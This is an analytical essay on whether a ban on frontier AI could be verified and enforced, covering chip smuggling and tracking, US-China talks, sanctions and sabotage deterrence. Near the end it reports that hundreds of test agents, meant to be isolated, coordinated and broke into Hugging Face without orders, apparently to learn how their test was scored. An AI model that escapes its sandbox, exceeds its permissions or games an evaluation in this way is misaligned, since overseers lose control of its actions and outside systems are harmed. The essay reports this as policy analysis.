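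The effect of rewards and asylum depends on how many people know the secret. In the earlier example, each insider had a 1-in-100,000 chance of exposing a violation in any year, so a project with 300 insiders had a 0.3% chance of being exposed that year. If rewards and asylum raised each insider's chance to 1 in 1,000, the project's chance of exposure would rise to 26%. For a project with 30 insiders, it would be only 3%.

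The number of insiders may fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Governments might respond by requiring AI systems to refuse forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that, with a few years of development, this was probably feasible for the AI of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable systems. The requirement would also be ineffective if a model's owner had trained it not to refuse.

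### Chips that have already gone missing

Export controls provide some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The official in charge of enforcement confirmed to members of Congress that smuggling was happening, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. One congresswoman said only 11 officers were checking how buyers abroad used American technology.

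Estimates of how much hardware has been diverted to China vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* separates evidence in court cases and trade records from modelled estimates. C4ADS, an American research group, searched trade records and found 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million. Prosecutors allege that one group diverted servers worth at least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025, and that a businessman in a separate case sent more than $300 million worth. The defendants in both cases are presumed innocent.

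Epoch AI used a model to estimate that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that this may be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, or possibly most of it. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, which Tom's Hardware calculates could be about 1.5 million chips of a recent type. The result of any such model depends heavily on assumptions about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

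Smuggled chips might not stay hidden under a treaty. Selling them is legal once they are in China, and universities have bought some through public contracts, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. If China joined a ban, it would have to declare those chips along with the rest. But nobody could check the declaration against sales records. Epoch's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million chips, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would be well within the uncertainty.

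Prosecutors in the smuggling cases say that smugglers used replica servers to fool the people who came to check. Sales staff at the companies that supplied the equipment often did these checks, and they had little reason to find a problem. Treaty inspectors would need to test the machines as well as count them, and they should not work for the seller.

### Attempts to track chips

Current monitoring efforts are modest but growing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange signals with distant servers. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make the signal travel faster. The method gives only a rough location,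 and it fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

Until recently the software was largely voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Around the start of December 2026, the company said it would require certain foreign firms that rent out AI chips to use the software, and it promised inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of those in Epoch's count.

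Congress may soon require advanced chips sent abroad to be tracked. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March, but according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, that version did not force companies to build in location tracking. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would now require a way to track either the chips' location or their inventory.

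A company can rent remote access to a chip in another country without moving it. A US rule issued in November 2026 restricts such access for companies based in China and some other countries. A treaty would have to cover who uses a chip and for what, as well as where it is.

These measures apply mainly to chips that companies export from now on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that existing chips must be found too, because the danger comes from how many chips go unmonitored, even if they become a small share of the total. The problem shrinks a little over time, as old chips wear out and newer ones outperform them.

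### Many sites, small experiments and copied models

A violator could also spread a training run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might be used together like this. The sites have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training, but researchers have been finding ways to reduce the amount. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect showed that a model could be trained on computers on three continents, though the run used only about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the strict cap.

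For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Inspectors can tell that a tracked chip is missing without knowing where it is. The 16-chip limit in Scher's draft treaty is based on the same reasoning, since it would leave little useful hardware outside monitored sites. The drawback is that inspectors would have far more places to watch.

Research is even harder to monitor. A study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that developers had worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is below the 16-chip limit, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its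 ideas worked at scale.

Scher, who wrote that paper, lists 28 ways to monitor research. One is to station auditors permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Another is to have AI review the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the reviewing AI. These methods suit companies that governments already know about. For secret projects, Scher relies on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and he admits that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes. He guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mostly because people would not want to break the law. That reluctance would deter academics and start-ups much more than people working on a project that a government had ordered.

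Finally, a trained model is a file, so someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place. Inspectors would not find a shortage, as they would if plutonium were stolen. Scher and Thiergart recommend closely monitoring the data centre and making it secure enough to keep a model's numbers from leaving. That would come too late for models already published. Copies still need chips to run, so controlling hardware would limit how many copies someone could use at once, though smaller models can run on ordinary computers.

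### Closer to plutonium or to germs?

AI compares differently with earlier technologies depending on the size of the run. The numbers of insiders for AI in this table are guesses.

| Forbidden activity | What a violator needs | Lawful work it resembles | Lawful sites to check | Likely insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFC-11 | A chemical plant | Almost none | Few, apart from feedstock plants | Workers, traders and many buyers |
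| Making material for a nuclear bomb | A large, specialised plant | Making reactor fuel | Hundreds | Often thousands |
| Making germ weapons | A laboratory, then a factory | Making vaccines and drugs | Thousands | A few, or 30,000 in the Soviet case |
| Training a model near a strict cap | About 1,000 chips | Ordinary business computing | More than 10,000 | Perhaps dozens |
| Training a model at today's frontier | 50,000 to 500,000 chips | Running AI for customers | Hundreds, perhaps over 1,000 | Hundreds or more |

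Monitoring a ban on frontier AI would have little in common with monitoring the ban on CFCs, because AI training releases no gas that other countries can detect and the lawful industry is enormous. Frontier training is more like making nuclear material. It needs scarce equipment and large sites, which outsiders can find, but they have to go inside to learn whether the work is lawful. Training near a strict cap is more like making germ weapons, because it needs only modest equipment that many lawful sites have, and a search that finds nothing proves little. If algorithms keep improving, dangerous training will need less equipment, and monitoring it will become more like monitoring germ weapons.

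There may also be less time to detect an AI violation than a nuclear one. Scher's group accepts that if the chips are left in place, a country might break out of the agreement too quickly to be stopped. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the group estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It chose to leave the chips in place to keep the benefits of existing AI and because it thought governments would be more likely to accept this.

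Specialists disagree most about whether monitors could check compliance without gaining access to too much sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe, who expect AI to fall into their "dead zone" for arms control, doubt it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but only if the research succeeds. If a device could reliably confirm that no forbidden training was taking place and reveal nothing else, inspectors would not need the access that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse. The 1987 missile treaty relied on a sensor of roughly that kind, at one factory and for one type of missile. An AI treaty would need the device to work on millions of chips, some in military data centres, against governments with years to study its weaknesses.

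## Whether states would join an AI ban and enforce it

Good monitoring would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out of a ban on frontier AI, or if one of them broke the ban and nobody could make that country stop. Those are the critic's first and third premises. Both depend on how much a government expects to gain by developing frontier AI anyway.

### What a government might gain by going ahead

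Suppose that building superintelligence alone is worth 10 to a country and that a catastrophe would cost it 100. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the country can expect:

10 − 100 × *p*

At a 5% chance, a government gains 5 by going ahead, and at 20% it loses 10. It breaks even at 10%, so a government that thinks the chance is higher would hold back even without a treaty.

Nobody can measure that chance, so two governments with the same evidence may draw opposite conclusions. A government that puts it at 20% would be in roughly the same position as the United States in 1987, which expected to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, while a government that puts it at 5% would want to win the race to develop AI.

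AI resembles CFCs less once a country takes a rival into account. Suppose a country loses 10 if only its rival goes ahead, neither gains an advantage if both do, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one or both go ahead.

| What the country believes and does | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 5%, holds back | 0 | −15 |
| Believes 5%, goes ahead | 5 | −5 |
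| Believes 20%, holds back | 0 | −30 |
| Believes 20%, goes ahead | −10 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better to go ahead whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. The United States escaped this prisoner's dilemma over ozone. At a 20% risk, a country does better to hold back only if its rival does too, so fear of the technology may not be enough to prevent a race. American cuts in CFCs spared some ozone even if other countries kept using them, but a country that gives up superintelligence protects nobody while its rival keeps building it.

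The kind of treaty governments need also depends on which figure they believe. Those that believe the 5% figure need to face a penalty of more than 5 for cheating, or more than 10 if others catch only half of all violations, while those that believe the 20% figure mainly need proof that the other side has stopped.

The model leaves out many factors, including military advantage, which could make going ahead worth far more than 10. If it were worth 50, a country would hold back only if it thought catastrophe was more likely than not. President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

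Companies have different incentives from countries, because their owners can lose no more than they have invested. If success would earn the owners 10 and ruin would cost them 20, they would go ahead at any risk below 50%. Some executives nevertheless say they would stop if others did. Hunt recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. A government that put the risk of ruin at 20% would give the same answer.

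People also misjudge odds, and the most optimistic developer will be the first to go ahead. Suppose each developer's estimate of the risk is equally likely to be 5%, 15% or 25%. A single developer has a one-in-three chance of landing below the 10% threshold and going ahead. The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 56% with two developers and 87% with five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A binding rule would help with it even if most developers were cautious.

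### What Washington and Beijing have said

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

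Trump repeated his objection at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, Voice of America reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has handled much of the diplomacy. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He had also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

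Beijing sounds friendlier to rules, but it has not offered to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, as quoted by Rediff (2026). A government can endorse that goal while building AI as fast as it can. In August 2025, China's cabinet adopted a plan for more than 90% of the economy's potential users to be using AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. A freeze would also leave American companies ahead, which gives Beijing a reason to prefer safety rules.

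In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the text, which are nearly identical, but the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

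Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

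Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Then, on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

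| Announcement | In writing? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (September) | Yes | More talks, with the next due by the end of November |
| Incident channel (September) | Yes | Setting up the channel, with no published list of incidents to report |
| Humans in major military decisions (November) | No | Nothing that an outsider could check |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | No | Nothing yet |

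None of this bans training AI models, limits chips or allows inspectors into data centres. Either government could double its spending on frontier AI without breaking a promise to the other. Even the military understanding has no agreed meaning. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

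Talks can still matter. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three analysts at an American security institute, says the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, then signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. This shows that rivals can start with a telephone line and later accept limits, although the hotline did not cause those treaties.

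Other contacts have grown. American and Chinese officers met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They were also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting.

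### Cutting off chips

Countries that join an AI ban could refuse to sell AI chips to those that don't, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. This should work well on most countries. A Gulf state or an Indian company that wants a frontier data centre has to buy chips from a supply chain that depends on firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If those countries and China agreed on a ban, almost any other country would find it easier to join than to build its own chip industry.

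An AI ban would be hard to enforce against China. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that American export controls have already failed there. Within a year of Washington tightening them, he says, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, though TSMC had been selling chips of that generation since 2018. The controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

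He also says Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China wants to build its own chip industry. Trump told reporters that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Each year of restrictions gives China more reason to develop replacements, so the threat to cut off chips may weaken before anyone can use it to support a treaty.

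The present chip controls also differ from the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which a country could escape by joining the treaty or by showing that it followed the same rules. The United States has not offered to lift the chip controls if China agrees to stop training frontier models, so they don't give China an incentive to agree. To create that incentive, the United States would have to promise chips for permitted uses in return for verified restraint, and accept that its rival might grow richer by using them.

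No country has comparable power to deny chips to the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment or parts that American companies cannot replace, but all three rely on American military protection. China has more leverage through rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended most of these for a year when Trump agreed to reduce some tariffs. Such pressure can win a trade concession, but it is less likely to make a government give up a technology it considers essential to leading the world. Seth reports that Bessent has warned that Washington would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains".

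### Closing markets and imposing sanctions

Governments without frontier laboratories could act against AI companies by excluding them from their markets. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, calls on every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company that expected to earn 30% of its revenue from a forbidden model in the countries that excluded it would lose that share and keep the other 70%. The loss might be enough to change its plans if the model were expensive to train or if the company could keep all its customers by offering a safer one. Exclusion would not deter a military project, which has no customers.

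Exclusion would also be hard to extend to an AI system's products. Customs officers had trouble identifying circuit boards that had been cleaned with CFCs, and they would have as much trouble identifying a drug designed by a banned model.

Sanctions on a whole country hurt more, but the UN Security Council cannot impose them on the United States or China because each has a veto. The two can still punish each other directly. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. Both cut most of those tariffs about a month later. The episode showed that each could do the other great harm and that neither wanted to endure it for long. Sanctions have kept North Korea poor for two decades without making it disarm, even though it was far less able to retaliate than China or the United States.

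### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that could not persuade or punish a rival might try to sabotage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposes deterrence based on this threat. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI, so no state would have much reason to try.

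The sabotage would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the project. A state could then have hackers or insiders quietly damage the training run. Next it could openly attack the power supply or cooling system, and finally it could bomb the data centre. The three writers think that major powers are already in this position, and they suggest making it more stable by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on the steps in advance. They offer the threat of sabotage as an alternative to a moratorium, but states that joined a ban could also use it to enforce the ban.

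Here too, whether the threat to attack is believable depends on how likely the country making it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose that a rival breaks a ban, and that a catastrophe or a war would each do 100 units of harm. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 5% chance of starting a war. A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% expects 20 units of harm if it resumes work as well. Attacking would prevent 10 of those on average and add 5 through the risk of war, so it should attack. A country that puts the chance at 5% expects only 5 units of harm from resuming. Attacking would prevent 2.5 and still add 5, so its threat would be a bluff. The rival has to guess which estimate the country holds.

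Critics doubt several other parts of the scheme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states cannot see one another's progress clearly and cannot count on sabotage to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, worries that a state might miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think the doctrine could make a crisis less stable by encouraging pre-emptive attacks.

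Past sabotage gives these critics some support. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. A training run is easier to restart than a centrifuge hall because engineers save copies of the model during training. Bombing does more lasting damage, but the strikes on Iran in 2025 left inspectors unable to say where its uranium was. A government that feared attack would also have reason to bury its data centres and split them up, which would make any ban harder to monitor.

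The best argument for the idea is that the threatened sabotage doesn't have to be certain to succeed. If a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and needs a year of uninterrupted work, even a moderate chance of repeated sabotage might make it a poor investment. The proposal also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. It focuses particularly on attempts to automate AI research completely, which might give one country a lead that no rival could close. Employees of the leading American companies said in July 2026 that their firms might be close to such automation, yet the September and November announcements include no red line about it. Washington and Beijing may be deterring each other in this way, but they have not said so publicly.

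### Who could hold the United States or China to a ban?

Withholding chips could get most countries other than the United States and China to join a ban, and sabotage might delay a small project. But outsiders have no reliable way to force the United States or China to stop. Each of these two governments would have to enforce the ban on its own companies and then worry about what the other was doing.

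Both states can control companies when they choose to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company had to disable them for every user, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The US government thus stopped one of the world's leading AI companies within its own legal system. Amir cites this as a failure because Anthropic said that rival systems could reproduce the weakness that had caused concern, but a rule that applied to every company would have covered those systems too.

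If either government broke the ban, the main penalty would be that the other resumed as well. Trade treaties rely on much the same threat. In the earlier table, a country that believes the 20% figure would lose 20 if the ban collapsed, so it would want to keep the ban. A country that believes the 5% figure would gain 5 while it cheated alone, then lose 5 in every later period when both were racing. If the periods are of equal length and it expects more than one of them after discovery, it would lose more than it gained by cheating.

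But the threat depends on there being later periods. If a secret head start gives the cheat an advantage that nobody can reverse, the critic's third premise is correct, and weak monitoring would make enforcement weak too.

### The best case for a ban

Supporters can point out that an AI ban would need very few countries at first. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier laboratories and, with a handful of partners, nearly all the advanced chips. A ban in the United States alone would gain very little time, because Chinese models trail by only about seven months. PauseAI says that such a ban, or even one only in California, would be enough for a time because everyone else is far behind, which may have been reasonable once.

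A government that came to see superintelligence as uncontrollable would also have a reason to stop other countries from building it, since their systems could harm its people too. Hunt makes this case for the military powers in particular. They are putting AI into their armed forces and so could lose control of their own weapons, which no general wants, whatever he thinks of rival countries.

The third argument is that a complete halt would be easier to enforce than detailed regulation. Regulators who allow some frontier work have to decide which computations are safe and update the list as methods change, and a partial ban is harder to verify than a complete one, as with CFCs. A violator could also get everything it needs from the legal industry, and might need only days to adapt an existing model. If governments had dismantled the chips and factories, rebuilding them would take years, which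 would leave time to negotiate.

This argument is sound about policing, but it does not show that governments would be more likely to agree to a halt. The features that make a halt easy to police (closed data centres, no exemptions) are the ones governments would most resist, so someone could reasonably prefer a weaker rule that countries will sign.

### The best case against one

Opponents first argue that an AI ban would require states to give up more than the ozone treaty did. Countries kept their refrigerators when they phased out CFCs. Existing AI may be an adequate substitute for superintelligence in most commercial uses, but nothing would replace a decisive military advantage. Even a government that doubts it could ever gain that advantage would fear that an enemy might.

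Amir responds to the modest version of the proposal, a conditional slowdown of the most capable systems, verified by the few countries able to build them. He thinks it would fail because each side would have to give something up today on the assumption that its rival was doing the same. He recommends restraints that help a country even if its rival ignores them, such as human control over lethal decisions and crisis communication between major powers.

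Those are almost exactly the restraints Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss in the autumn of 2026, which supports his analysis. I doubt that both enforce themselves, though. A telephone line is useful to whoever has one, but an army that waits for a human to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. If so, even the Shenzhen understanding needs some of the trust that Amir says is missing.

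Apart from trust, the two cases differ mainly on whether leaders expect to control superintelligence. American officials' public statements are consistent with a low estimate of the danger, or at least a lower one than that of a ban's supporters. Bessent's first response to the threat from AI is to stay ahead of China. Xi's remarks are too general to show how high he thinks the risk is.

### Could a crisis change their minds?

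The ozone hole changed the politics of CFCs before anyone could explain it, and supporters of an AI ban hope an accident will do the same for AI. PauseAI advises campaigners to have proposals ready for such a "warning shot", though one may already have happened.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered the attack, and researchers had been warning about this kind of behaviour.

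Diplomats reacted at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel said that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, according to Aguirre. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Days later, he and Xi agreed on their incident channel.

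More break-ins followed. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* mentions intrusions by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and similar reports from other laboratories. By 20 November Trump's tone had changed. Frudd reports that he said the technology might be "too super", promised guardrails, and told Fox News he was open to "moderate regulations", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He was also under pressure at home. KJZZ notes that growing technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director, and that voters in both parties had opposed unlimited data-centre building.

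The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed probably affected governments. In two months the American president went from wanting no change to promising some. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the attack, because outages, an election and a series of summits all fell in the same period. Governments have also adopted far weaker measures than campaigners want. Members of Congress introduced a bill for a permanent ban, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on development.

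It is too early to call this a failure. By early December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Diplomats had agreed to nothing new that soon after scientists reported the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report, and the original treaty did not ban CFCs.

The more serious difference is that an ozone hole is of no use to anyone, whereas an AI system that breaks into companies without orders is alarming but also evidence that AI is a powerful weapon. Suppose that before an attack a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the loss from a catastrophe at 100, and the prize for building AI at 10. It then expects to gain 5 by going ahead alone. After the attack it raises the chance to 8% and the prize to 15, so it expects to gain 7. The government is now more eager to build AI, even though it is also more afraid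 of it.

Bessent's comments in November fit that pattern. He called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". That same week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. A crisis that people could blame on a foreign rival would probably strengthen this response, but a ban would be more likely if the crisis happened in a company's own country, at the company's own expense, and the company plainly could not control it.

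The Hugging Face attack was closer to that second kind, which may explain why the loudest demands for limits have come from inside the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, said in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor of the American bill, shared the essay and said that a pause and a ban "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. But her party would not take control of Congress until January, and the president could veto any bill it passed.
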